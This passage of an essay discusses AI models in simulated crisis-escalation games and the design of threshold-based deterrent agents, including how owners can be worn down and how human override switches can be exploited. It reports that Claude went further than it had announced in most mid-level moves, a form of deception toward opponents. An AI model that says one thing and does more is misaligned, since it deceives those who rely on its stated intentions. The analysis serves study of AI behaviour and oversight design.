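The games also suggest that an agent can have a record of its opponent's behaviour and fail to use it. Each model could see its opponent's last five announcements and actions, and major deceptions stayed visible for longer. Claude did what it had announced in 84 per cent of its low-level moves, but went further than announced in 70 per cent of its mid-level ones. According to Payne, its opponents failed to adapt although the pattern was visible. They also treated accidents as deliberate aggression, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended.

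This is weak evidence about small steps in particular. Payne did not give any model a fixed threshold or compare one large advance with a series of small ones. The 25 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated after milder moves. No model chose any of the eight concession options, but the scoring gave territory to the more aggressive side, so conceding would usually have led to a loss. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios from those without, and 21 games are too few to separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario with confidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

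The results show that rivals can exploit a restrained agent even when it has no exact threshold for them to find. GPT-5.2's opponents only needed to notice that it usually held back.

### Who can change the threshold?

An agent that never forgets or hesitates still has owners who can change its settings, and a challenger may be able to wear them down instead. Suppose the challenger crosses the line very slightly, accepts a mild penalty, and complains that the agent is being unreasonable. If the owners raise the threshold T by 10 per cent to avoid another dispute, and do the same after each of the next nine, T will have risen from 10 to about 26. Each increase looks modest beside the last. Israel retreated from one nuclear line to the next in this way, with no program involved.

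The owners could apply a cumulative rule to themselves by judging every proposed change against the original value of T. They could also require a large majority, or a delay before any change takes effect. These safeguards would make the agent harder to wear down, but they would also make a badly chosen threshold harder to correct.

An emergency switch raises the same problem. Somebody in Petrov's position needs to be able to stop a response to a false alarm. But a challenger that knows this can try to persuade that person that its latest step is too small to matter. The owners could let the person reject a faulty reading but not excuse a real crossing of the threshold. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, and an official who wants to avoid a war will be tempted to blame the sensor.
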